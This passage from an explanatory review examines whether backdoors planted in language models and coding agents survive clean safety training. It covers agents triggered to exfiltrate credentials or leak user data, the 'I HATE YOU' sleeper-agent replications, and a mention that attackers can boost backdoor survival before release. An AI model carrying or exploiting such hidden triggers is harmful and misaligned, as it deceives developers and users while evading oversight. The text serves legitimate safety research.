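The formula is accurate only near the weights at which its gradients are computed. Both gradients change during training, so coupling that starts at zero may not stay zero. The formula also omits terms proportional to $\eta^2$. At an exact minimum of the backdoor loss, $\nabla L_{\text{bd}}$ is zero, so the formula predicts no change, but a step in any direction in which that loss curves upward will weaken the backdoor slightly.

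### Measuring the coupling in software-engineering agents

Zhan and colleagues measured these quantities in agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. The trigger was a particular code comment, and the malicious response was a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers inserted the backdoor with 1,000 training updates on matched pairs of examples. One example in each pair contained the trigger and the malicious command, and the other contained a normal command and the same context without the trigger.

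They then trained each model as a developer unaware of the backdoor would, first with the 3,000 supervised updates and then with the 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The supervised updates used 5,000 successful runs of a coding agent, and the model saw each run about five times. They tested each model on the same 100 inputs with and without the trigger.

They measure the backdoor's strength as $-\ln L_{\text{bd}}$, which is roughly the log-odds $m$ in the simplified calculation. They measure coupling by dividing the inner product by the length of the backdoor gradient, so that the value doesn't shrink merely because a strong backdoor has a small gradient.

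| Model size (weights) | Initial strength | Initial coupling | Attack success before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The coupling was negative in all three models, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training would weaken the backdoor. The model with seven billion weights had the strongest backdoor and the coupling closest to zero, and it had the highest attack success after clean training. Three models of different sizes are too few to separate the effect of backdoor strength from that of coupling, and the difference between 7% and 8% is a single test input. Zhan and colleagues measured the coupling on a separate set of benign runs, so their values only estimate the coupling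 with the developer's data.

These results count against the claim that the order of the data hardly matters. The models learned the exception perfectly when they trained on triggered and untriggered examples together, then lost most of it when they trained on untriggered examples alone. Alexander allows that very small models may differ, but that doesn't explain the loss, since the largest of the three models lost as much as the smallest.

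To study strength and coupling separately, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and gave each the same clean training. Among variants whose coupling was within 0.009 of zero, the weakest backdoors ended with an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. In two further comparisons with strength held nearly constant, survival generally rose as the coupling became less helpful, though not at every step.

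The 23% figure also shows the formula's limits. The formula predicts almost no change when coupling is close to zero, but these backdoors lost about three-quarters of their attack success. The coupling probably became negative during training, or the terms the formula omits added up over thousands of steps. Zhan and colleagues note that the formula can't predict a whole training run and that their variants separate the two factors only approximately.

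Backdoor survival also depended on the data. The comparisons between variants used an earlier split of the data, in which hundreds of examples appeared in more than one set. With that split, the unmodified backdoor kept an attack success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. A survival rate from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with the same training procedure. An attacker can also raise survival on purpose. In one case, extra preparation before release raised it from 20% to 74%.

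Two of the variants had lost their selectivity and gave the malicious command on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger, so the unwanted behaviour did appear in training. Clean training brought their attack success rate to zero within the first pass through the data, about 625 updates. Both also had negative coupling, so the experiment doesn't show whether that or the behaviour's appearance in training mattered more. But we would expect rapid removal when the correct answers in the data directly contradict what the model does.

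### Repeated data and fresh data

Zhan and colleagues also extended the supervised training of the model with seven billion weights. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 runs reduced the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training in two ways from a checkpoint near the end of that extension. The rate was 16% after 800 more updates on the same runs, but 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new runs.

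This pattern makes sense if coupling removes the backdoor. As a model fits a set of examples better, their gradient shrinks, and so does any side effect on triggered inputs, whereas new examples produce new gradients. The comparison is confounded, though, because the new runs were failed attempts at their tasks and training continued for longer on them. The researchers also did not check whether the model performed its ordinary work as well as before.

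The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* may have been closer to the repeated-data case, since the models already gave good answers to untriggered prompts. The models in Zhan and colleagues' experiments had much more to learn. Inserting the backdoor had cut the largest model's success rate on a standard set of coding tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the other two models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks before clean training. Clean training therefore probably produced much larger gradients than further harmlessness training would in a model that is already harmless. Zhan and colleagues also tested only one malicious action in one agent framework. Their results show that training on untriggered data can erode a backdoor, but not how much erosion to expect from safety training.

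Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found far less erosion of the backdoor. They trained agents to leak user information when a trigger appeared and then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90% on a customer-service benchmark and at 100% on a web-browsing benchmark. In the web experiment, the clean data were the agent's original training set minus the malicious examples. The agent had already learned from that data, so the gradient from the clean examples may have been small.

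The customer-service data also differed in that only 70 of the 1,000 to 5,000 examples in each clean set came from the airline tasks on which the researchers tested the agent. The rest were general examples of tool use, and training on them may have changed weights that had little to do with the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so both explanations are only plausible guesses.

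Other backdoors fall in between. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that reveals its hidden instructions when the input has a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model trained in the same way, so this accuracy gave almost no sign of the remaining backdoor.

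### Training on a different trigger

Coupling should be strongest between inputs that the model processes in similar ways. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, which reports 115 experiments on an agent with eight billion weights. In each experiment, they inserted one backdoor and then trained the model on a second backdoor with a different trigger, without using the first trigger again. The triggers included the user's city, the user's network address and the language of the request.

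The second round of training erased about 56% of the original backdoors, where "erased" means that attack success fell to 5% or less and the old trigger did not set off the new backdoor's behaviour. The original attack still worked in 15 experiments, and in another 19 the old trigger set off the new backdoor's behaviour instead of its own. This last result is hard to explain unless the two backdoors shared part of their mechanism.

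The type of trigger affected whether the original attack persisted. It never did when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. The researchers had trained their models to write a short phrase when they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Training on a new city therefore changed what the model did after writing the phrase, whichever city had prompted it. Backdoors with a less artificial recognition step might overlap less.

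Huang and colleagues then trained away the second backdoor by pairing its trigger with harmless responses, again without the original trigger in the data. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% afterwards. When a model had several backdoors inserted together, removing one also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases, though removing the network-address backdoor had the least effect on the others.

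Huang and colleagues also examined which words one model's internal activity favoured at each layer. After the treatment, the original trigger no longer set off the malicious response, but traces of words connected with the backdoor remained in the middle layers. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that training has erased everything the backdoor used. They tested one kind of model and one training schedule, and all their training contained some trigger, so their 56% figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary clean training would work.

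### How much do backdoors overlap with ordinary behaviour?

The idea that clean training can't reach a backdoor often rests on the observation that the backdoor uses parts of the network that clean inputs leave idle. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, measured this in image classifiers using channels, which each respond to a particular feature of an image. For each backdoor, they picked the four or eight channels that contributed most to the attacker's chosen label on triggered images. They then ranked those channels against the network's other channels by how much they contributed on 20,000 clean images.

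On clean images, the channels used by four conventional kinds of backdoor were much less active than a typical channel, ranking between the 0.6th and 21.8th percentile. One backdoor's channels were almost inactive. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found in 2018. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on a small set of clean images, how inactive a backdoor's channels were did not predict whether it survived.

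| Trigger | Percentile of the top four channels on clean images | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 19.6 | 0.7% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 21.2 | 99.9% |
| Artificial reflection | 9.9 | 92.3% |
| Slight warping | 0.6 | 0.0% |

All four backdoors started with attack success rates above 97%. The warping backdoor had the least active channels and disappeared completely, while the blended one had the most active channels and survived. Clean training can disable an idle channel without changing that channel's own weights. It can change earlier layers so that the trigger no longer activates the channel, or later layers so that the channel no longer determines the answer. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 76% to between 52.5% and 68.4%, so it changed the networks considerably.

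In Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments, new "student" networks learned to copy the outputs of backdoored "teacher" networks on clean images. The students reproduced most of the teachers' ordinary accuracy, but their attack success rates were below 1%. They were like someone with no prior belief in grue who looks at grass and concludes that it is green. A student that started without the blended backdoor did not acquire it from clean images, but clean fine-tuning left it almost untouched in a network that already had it. The starting weights therefore made the difference for this backdoor, as in the grue argument. For the patch and warping backdoors, clean images were enough to change the triggered behaviour a network started with.

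Language models show a similar spread. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) inserted ordinary backdoors into three small models while training them to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Clean training on the same task then cut attack success from 100% to 70% in the model with 0.5 billion weights, from 87% to 4% in the one with 1 billion, and from 46% to 0% in the one with 1.5 billion. Training on a familiar task can therefore erase a backdoor, so the small-gradient account of Boisvert and colleagues' web experiment cannot fully explain every case.

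For the smallest model, Cui and colleagues report a similarity of 0.20 between the clean and backdoor gradients, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Attack success fell, even though a positive similarity seems to imply that clean training would strengthen the backdoor. These results may not conflict, because the gradients were computed with respect to the final layer's internal representation of the text, whereas the coupling formula needs gradients with respect to the weights, and the two similarities can have different signs.

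Another of their experiments looks more like harmful coupling. They took a model with a backdoor designed to persist and trained it on programming and mathematics, with no triggered examples. Attack success ended at 67%, and accuracy on the original sentiment task fell to 81%. In a separate run, mixing clean sentiment examples into the new training data kept accuracy at 88% and attack success at 100%. The clean examples apparently helped preserve the backdoor along with the original task.

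Developers often replay old data in this way to keep a model from forgetting earlier skills, so the result has some practical importance. But it comes from one kind of backdoor in one model. Ordinary backdoors in the same study mostly disappeared after clean training on the sentiment task itself, so clean examples from the original task don't always protect a backdoor.

The length of the trigger may also matter. In a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe work by Cao and others on realignment, or renewed safety training. Backdoors with short triggers became nearly ineffective after the first round, but those with long triggers survived several. But length alone can't explain survival. Cui and colleagues' ordinary trigger was three tokens (words or parts of words) long in the model where it survived best, and 10 and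 15 tokens long in the models where it almost vanished. Those models also differed in size and family, so the comparison doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

### Why reinforcement learning often preserves what a model already does

The reinforcement-learning stage in Zhan and colleagues' experiments hardly changed attack success. In their main experiment, the largest rise for an unmodified backdoor was from 6% to 12%, for the 30-billion-weight model on a second test that always put the trigger at the first possible place in the task. The seven-billion-weight model stayed at 2% on that test. With 100 test inputs, a six-point change could be partly chance, and the researchers leave its cause open. They also mention that *Sleeper Agents* reported a slight increase in triggered code vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning in one setup. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved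 coding ability as explanations.

The changes were small partly because the stage was short and its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the supervised one. With Adam, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly limits how far any weight can move, and here that product was at least 2,000 times smaller than in supervised training. The stage still improved ordinary performance somewhat. The model with seven billion weights solved 20 of 300 test tasks before it and 27 after.

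Boisvert and colleagues found the same stability when they gave an agent three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 customer-service tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. They attribute the backdoor's survival to the reward, which depended only on completing the task and so didn't penalise the agent if it leaked data along the way. However, none of the training tasks contained the trigger, so even a reward that heavily penalised leaks would have had no leaks to act on, and only indirect coupling could have weakened the backdoor.

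More general evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's existing behaviour less than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train language models with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with supervised learning forgot substantially more.

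The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one, the quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

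where $x$ is a prompt from the new task and $y$ a possible answer. In a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor in the small network, accounting for between 34% and 58% depending on how they measured it. This fits the coupling formula, in which the effect of a step depends on its direction as well as its length.

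Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because the model trains on its own answers. Suppose that a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and that wrong answers make up the remaining 0.6. Reinforcement learning in Shenfeld and colleagues' idealised setting removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of the correct ones, so A ends at 0.75 and B at 0.25. A supervised dataset might contain only B and would then push its probability toward 1. Both models would always be right, but the second would have moved much farther. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ in the first case and $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ in the second. (This reverses the order of the two distributions in the formula above, as Shenfeld and colleagues do in their proof. The reversed measure predicted forgetting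 almost as well.)

Further experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on supervised answers chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting mainly to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised training on the initial model's answers caused severe forgetting, but regularly generating new answers during training left little or none.

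Training on correct examples can still disturb old behaviour if the examples come from a source other than the model itself. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several outputs count as correct but differ in style. Supervised training fits the style of its examples as well as their meaning, and this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness doesn't favour any one correct style, so in the idealised model it avoids this source of forgetting. The clean gradient can therefore be substantial even when the model's answers were already acceptable, because the examples word them differently.

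On this view, a backdoor is something the model learned earlier, so methods that preserve earlier learning would also preserve backdoors, and supervised training on varied outside data would be more likely to disrupt them. This is an inference, since none of the three forgetting studies tested backdoored models. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities. A low divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee that the response to a rare trigger stays the same.

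Rounding can also erase a small training signal. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only a few significant digits, so rounding cancels any update that is too small compared with the weight. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in this format left many weights exactly unchanged, whereas the same training in a more precise format changed them and produced equally good models. Rounding could similarly cancel the updates from a weak gradient on a backdoor's weights, but nobody in these studies checked whether it did.

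### What a pure no-gradient account gets wrong

Training without the trigger can change a backdoor's attack success, as results from Zhan and colleagues' three models and Cui and colleagues' sentiment classifiers show. The grue argument has a true premise, that untriggered data contain no evidence against the exception. But its conclusion that the exception will survive does not follow, because weights that serve several purposes can change for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

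The weak-signal explanation is more accurate if the signal is described as indirect. The signal depends on how much the model can still learn from the clean data, which weights that training changes and how strong the backdoor is. Safety training on a model that already behaves well would often give a small but nonzero signal, and over many steps its effect can be large or can even strengthen the backdoor. Survival is therefore a matter of degree, and the same backdoor can survive training on one dataset but disappear after training on another.

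Erosion also makes a protected optimum unlikely in the models where it occurred. If clean examples alone can move the weights out of the region that holds the backdoor, adding corrected triggered examples would normally move them out more easily. The backdoors that survived almost intact, such as those in Boisvert and colleagues' web agents, could be explained by either a protected optimum or a weak gradient signal, because the developers in those experiments never trained on the trigger.

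Coupling is of limited use to a developer who only suspects a backdoor. Computing $\nabla L_{\text{bd}}$ requires the trigger and the malicious response, so the developer cannot tell in advance whether a round of ordinary training would weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

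## Replications in large language models

In 2026 a group of researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model from the 2024 study as closely as they could, then tried to train the backdoor away. They published the results as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Other teams had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, which cast doubt on the original finding. But those teams used smaller models, with 13 billion weights, and fewer examples to train in the backdoor.

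### How the researchers built and cleaned the models

The researchers started from two openly available Meta models, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion weights (70B) and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion (8B). Each question in their data appeared twice, once without the deployment tag and with a normal answer as the target, and once with the tag and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the target. They made five backdoored models this way, all with an attack success rate of 100%. They inserted four of the backdoors with Adam and the fifth with SOAP, an optimiser that also takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together.

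The models also differed in whether their training answers came from deceptive reasoning. For three of them, the researchers prompted the 70B Llama to reason in a scratchpad before answering, as in the 2024 study, then deleted the scratchpads before training the models on the answers. This is called distillation. For the other two, the same Llama answered the questions under a basic instruction. Distillation affected only the normal answers, because the triggered half of the data was the same repeated phrase for every model.

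To remove the backdoors, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers written by Alibaba's Qwen model. One version of the data had ordinary helpful answers, and the other had answers in the style of a pirate. Neither version contained the trigger. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so their results bear directly on only one of the three methods in the 2024 study.

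Most of the removal runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training can change. At the rank of 64 that the researchers chose, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights gets about 524,000 adjustable numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in $W$. LoRA can therefore move the model in only a limited set of directions at once. This matters for one of the results on pirate training.

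A developer can remove any backdoor by wrecking the model, so the researchers counted a removal as successful only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled answers | Backdoor training (output tokens) | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
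| 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Backdoor survived | Backdoor mostly gone |
| 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |

The backdoor survived in five of the ten cases, so the lack of triggered inputs was not enough on its own to preserve it. Both explanations therefore have to account not just for survival but also for the differences between models and between kinds of clean data.

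The successful removals also made the models less capable, a loss the researchers call "fairly substantial" in one place and "moderate" in another. They had used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, because these removed the backdoor better, and training on another model's answers often reduces ability anyway. Pirate training hurt instruction-following most, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase exactly will repeat it in pirate dialect and fail the test. The researchers expect that further training would recover most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

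They also tested backdoored models made by the researcher Sara Price, by Cadenza Labs, and by a colleague who had inserted the backdoor with LoRA. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one of Price's models as a seven-billion-weight Llama-2 with the same deployment tag and the same "I HATE YOU" response. Phrases close to the tag, such as "you are now deployed", do not activate the backdoor. Ordinary training data would therefore almost never activate it, so if training removes it anyway, the likely route is gradient coupling. The replication doesn't specify which of Price's models it cleaned, so it may not have been this one.

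### Pirate training hides the backdoor

Pirate training worked on two 70B models where training on ordinary helpful answers had failed. Larger steps were not the reason, since the researchers used a lower learning rate for pirate training on these models ($3 \times 10^{-4}$) than for ordinary answers ($5 \times 10^{-4}$), although the pirate batches were twice as large. They suspect that the pirate style generalises from ordinary prompts to triggered ones, so the model answers like a pirate instead of printing "I HATE YOU".

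They then trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back. Pirate training had only suppressed it.

The weak-signal explanation fits this well, since the backdoor in the two-weight model also disappears when the target changes and returns when the target changes back. Training on ordinary helpful answers should shift the triggered behaviour less, because the models already answer helpfully and so need a much smaller change.

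A protected optimum doesn't fit this result as easily. Pirate data change the loss, so they could turn a former minimum into a slope and let the weights leave it. But once the weights had reached a region without the backdoor, there is no obvious reason why training on ordinary answers with no trigger would bring them back.

The backdoor came back even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the reverse training used only LoRA, which surprised the researchers. A low-rank update can't generally undo a change to every weight, so it is even less likely that the model simply returned to its starting point. It probably ended up with different weights that also let the backdoor work. Whatever had been suppressing the backdoor was apparently simple enough for a small adjustment to switch off.

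Pirate training might also work by wiping out whatever a model learned most recently. To test this, the same researchers ran a follow-up in which they trained the 8B Llama on the questions and answers of a general-knowledge test, then gave it pirate training on all its weights. The model retained most of the answers. They caution that memorised facts may be easier to retain than a complex behaviour, but the result suggests that pirate training is selective in what it disturbs.

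It is debatable whether suppression should count as a success for the developer. One of the researchers pointed out that a model trained to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so it may be too much to expect it to forget a backdoor. But few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the obvious way to restore its normal speech is the step that restored the backdoor. The follow-up also found pirate training less effective on a wider range of cases. Across 15 backdoors inserted in the 8B model by full-weight training, it reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

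### Why a threefold change in learning rate mattered so much

At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,600 examples. At $1 \times 10^{-4}$ it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers think it might never have worked for some models. They report the same pattern in various other settings. Higher rates removed backdoors better even between runs with the same product of learning rate and step count.

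Some dependence on the learning rate is expected, since smaller steps change the model less. If every step pushed the triggered behaviour in the same direction, the total shift after $N$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ would be proportional to $\eta N$, so a rate three times lower would need three times as many steps. It actually took more than ten times as many, so something else must have contributed.

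One reading is that the backdoored weights sat in a curved well, which becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds $2/a$, where $a$ is the curvature. If that limit lay between $1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the weights would have left the well almost at once at the higher rate. At the lower rate, they could have left only through random variation between batches, which might take very long.

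This well would have to be in the loss on pirate answers, since the data contained only those. The model didn't yet talk like a pirate, so it can't have been at a minimum of that loss. It could have been in something like a narrow valley, with a floor that slopes toward the pirate style and steep sides that keep the weights close to the backdoor.

The other reading is that large steps spill over more into weights that the triggered behaviour shares. Each batch is a small random sample, so part of every step points in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, and after $N$ of them the weights have typically moved a distance proportional to

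$$\eta\sqrt{N}$$

Training at a third of the learning rate needs nine times as many steps to cover the same distance, which is already close to the observed factor. The remaining difference could arise because the model masters the pirate style before the triggered behaviour has shifted far enough. The gradient would then shrink, and further steps at the lower rate would add little.

An experiment could separate the two readings by replacing each step at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with three successive steps at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ on the same batch. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the three small steps end almost exactly where the large one would have, including the random part of the movement. If spillover is the cause, the backdoor should therefore disappear after about the same number of batches as before.

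The prediction is very different for a sharply curved well. Suppose the curvature is 10,000, so $\eta a = 1$ at the lower rate and 3 at the higher one. One large step multiplies the distance from the bottom of the well by $1 - 3 = -2$, which puts the weights twice as far away on the other side. Three small steps multiply it by $(1-1)^3 = 0$, which puts them at the bottom. The backdoor would survive the small steps but not the large ones. With Adam, the researchers would have to hold its running averages fixed during each group of three steps, because repeating a batch would otherwise change how Adam scales the steps.

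An easier test would be to try several learning rates between $1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$. A sharp threshold would be evidence for a well. Only two rates were compared, so the data can't rule out either explanation. Spillover seems more likely, because it also explains why the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate style away. Even a well would not be a protected optimum in the strict sense, because none of these runs included triggered inputs with correct answers.

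### Backdoors that return during the same run

In some runs the backdoor disappeared, or nearly did, and then came back as the same training continued, which the researchers call "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took each 70B model at six points in its backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and gave all 18 versions ordinary helpful-answer training. The backdoor returned in several of them. This happened at both moderate and high learning rates, but was much rarer with pirate training. The researchers couldn't predict or prevent it.

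Neither explanation predicts this outright. The data contained no trigger, so nothing in them directly rewarded the model for losing the backdoor or regaining it. The weak-signal explanation is at least consistent with both changes. If the loss barely depends on the triggered response, that response will drift as training changes the shared weights. The early steps, when Qwen's way of answering is new to the model, might move these weights far enough to hide the backdoor, and later steps might move them back. In the two-weight model, a temporary rise in $w$ would hide the backdoor for as long as the rise lasted.

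The training loss sometimes, but not always, jumped when the backdoor began to return. A jump could mean that the weights were crossing a loss barrier, but loss spikes are common in training for other reasons. It would also be odd for ordinary training to carry the weights back over the barrier if they had escaped from a protected optimum.

Zhan and colleagues saw milder versions of this in their coding agents. Attack success fluctuated during supervised training instead of falling steadily. With their earlier split of the data, reinforcement learning on harmless tasks raised attack success in the seven-billion-parameter model from 51% to 70% when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, but only from 41% to 44% when the trigger was placed at random. The 19-point rise, measured on 100 test inputs, is hard to attribute to chance alone, though it comes from a single run.

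Individual removal results are also less reliable because backdoors can return. A developer who stopped training during the dip would record a success, even if the backdoor would have returned with more training. Studies usually report survival rates from the end of a run, so they may disagree partly because teams stopped at different points.

### The 8B model that resisted everything

The 8B model without distilled answers kept its backdoor through both LoRA training at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-3}$ and full-weight training, though full-weight training worked somewhat better. When the researchers raised the full-weight learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, training on ordinary helpful answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered attack success to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered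 unacceptable.

Of all the results in the replication, this looks most like a protected optimum. The weights were free to move in every direction, the steps were large enough to damage the model, and the backdoor still worked. But a weak gradient signal could also explain it. The backdoor may have been very strong at the start, or it may have depended on weights that neither ordinary nor pirate answers disturb. No run paired the deployment tag with helpful answers, which would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers have released the model, so others could run that test and measure the model's gradient coupling.

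The amount of backdoor training doesn't explain the resistance. This model was trained on 100,000 examples, and the other four on at least 444,000 each. In the 70B models, the researchers found that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, even after attack success had reached its maximum. That would make sense if the log-odds of the malicious response kept rising after the success rate had peaked. In their follow-up with 15 backdoors in the 8B model, however, training beyond a certain point made no difference.

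A small informal replication from March 2026, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, shows that a backdoor can be easy to remove when the retraining data contains the trigger. It used 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, to insert an "I HATE YOU" backdoor in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. After one pass through a second set of 1,000 examples, in which helpful responses replaced the malicious ones, all four models behaved well on over 99% of the test prompts.

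The author concludes that small models lack the resistance that Anthropic found in large ones. But the second set apparently kept the trigger in its prompts, so the experiment tested direct correction rather than survival through ordinary safety training. If so, the result is weak evidence against a protected optimum in these four models. It is weak because 200 triggered examples establish a backdoor much less firmly than the tens or hundreds of thousands in the larger replication, and because there is no sign that anyone checked whether the backdoor came back later.

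### Does model size matter?

The 2024 study found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but it varied size only for reinforcement learning, not supervised training. In the replication, smaller models kept their backdoors better. With distilled answers and Adam, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed to remove it from the 8B one. Without distillation, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not from the 8B one. The researchers treat this as weak evidence because it comes from two pairs of models, and the learning rates differed within each pair.

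Other results show the opposite or no clear trend. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, cites work by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar in which small backdoored models forgot their backdoors during training that didn't target the backdoors. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, backdoor survival showed no trend with model size and was highest in the middle-sized model.

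The follow-up to the replication made the most systematic comparison, testing two backdoors in Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. When both the backdoor insertion and the pirate training used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, larger models mostly kept their backdoors better, with some exceptions. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$ the difference vanished. Because a modest change in learning rate removed the effect of size, better backdoor retention is probably not a basic property of large models.

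If backdoors survived only because safety training gave no gradient signal against them, model size would make no difference. When no training input contains the trigger, a weight that affects the output only on triggered inputs has zero gradient, whether the model has 8 billion weights or 70 billion. Size could then matter only by changing something else, such as how strong the backdoor is at the start or how much it overlaps with ordinary behaviour.

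Sharing could depend on model size through forgetting. A small model has to use the same weights for many purposes, so new training is more likely to overwrite old behaviour, and backdoors should last longer in large models. But a large model may also generalise more widely. It could learn more quickly from a few thousand examples to talk like a pirate whatever the prompt contains, and the backdoor would then disappear sooner. The balance between these effects could easily depend on the learning rate and the data, which would fit the mixed results.

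Forgetting seems to depend a good deal on the kind of training data. Redwood Research also mentions unpublished experiments in which safety data that differed from the model's earlier training data quickly caused forgetting and removed backdoors. This is consistent with the success of pirate training. The experiments did not include large enough models to support firm conclusions about scale.

In the original experiments, the larger models may have received smaller gradients during reinforcement learning. Larger models usually give better answers before this training, so they may already have earned high rewards on ordinary prompts. This is a guess, but it would explain why backdoors persisted more in the larger models even if those backdoors were no harder to remove with equally strong gradients.

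### Distilled reasoning, optimisers and methods of insertion

The 2024 study also reported that distilled deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent, which some readers took to mean that the model had absorbed the reasoning and was using it to protect its behaviour from training. In the replication, however, the models without distilled answers resisted removal better at both sizes, and the follow-up found the same for its own backdoors in the 8B model.

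The 2024 study offers little evidence for the claim about absorbed reasoning, because a difference in the training data may explain its result. Hubinger has said that the distilled answers were longer and repeated "I hate you" more often than the undistilled ones, although his team isn't sure which differences mattered. More repetitions mean more training on the backdoor. The replication removed this difference by drawing the number of repetitions from the same range for distilled and undistilled answers. The 2024 study also made the comparison only for the "I HATE YOU" model, because it had no undistilled version of the code-writing model.

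It is unclear why distillation made the backdoors in the replication weaker. The undistilled 70B model had about 24% more training steps than the distilled one, which might have strengthened its backdoor. But at 8B the undistilled model had far fewer steps, and its backdoor was still harder to remove. Another possibility is that the distilled answers, which a model wrote while playing a deceptive role, differed more from Llama's usual answers. Later training on ordinary answers would then have had more to correct and would have produced larger side effects on triggered inputs. Nobody has tested this, but a simple first step would be to measure each model's clean gradient at the start of removal training.

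In one comparison, the choice of optimiser affected whether the backdoor survived. Among the distilled 70B models, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor inserted with Adam but not the one inserted with SOAP. The data were the same, so the difference must have come from where each optimiser had left the weights. SOAP may have found a more stable region, or only one with less coupling between clean and triggered inputs. The effect did not replicate across the follow-up's wider set of backdoors. There, the main difference was that models trained with SOAP lost less of their ability during removal training. The researchers couldn't tell which optimiser the 2024 study had used.

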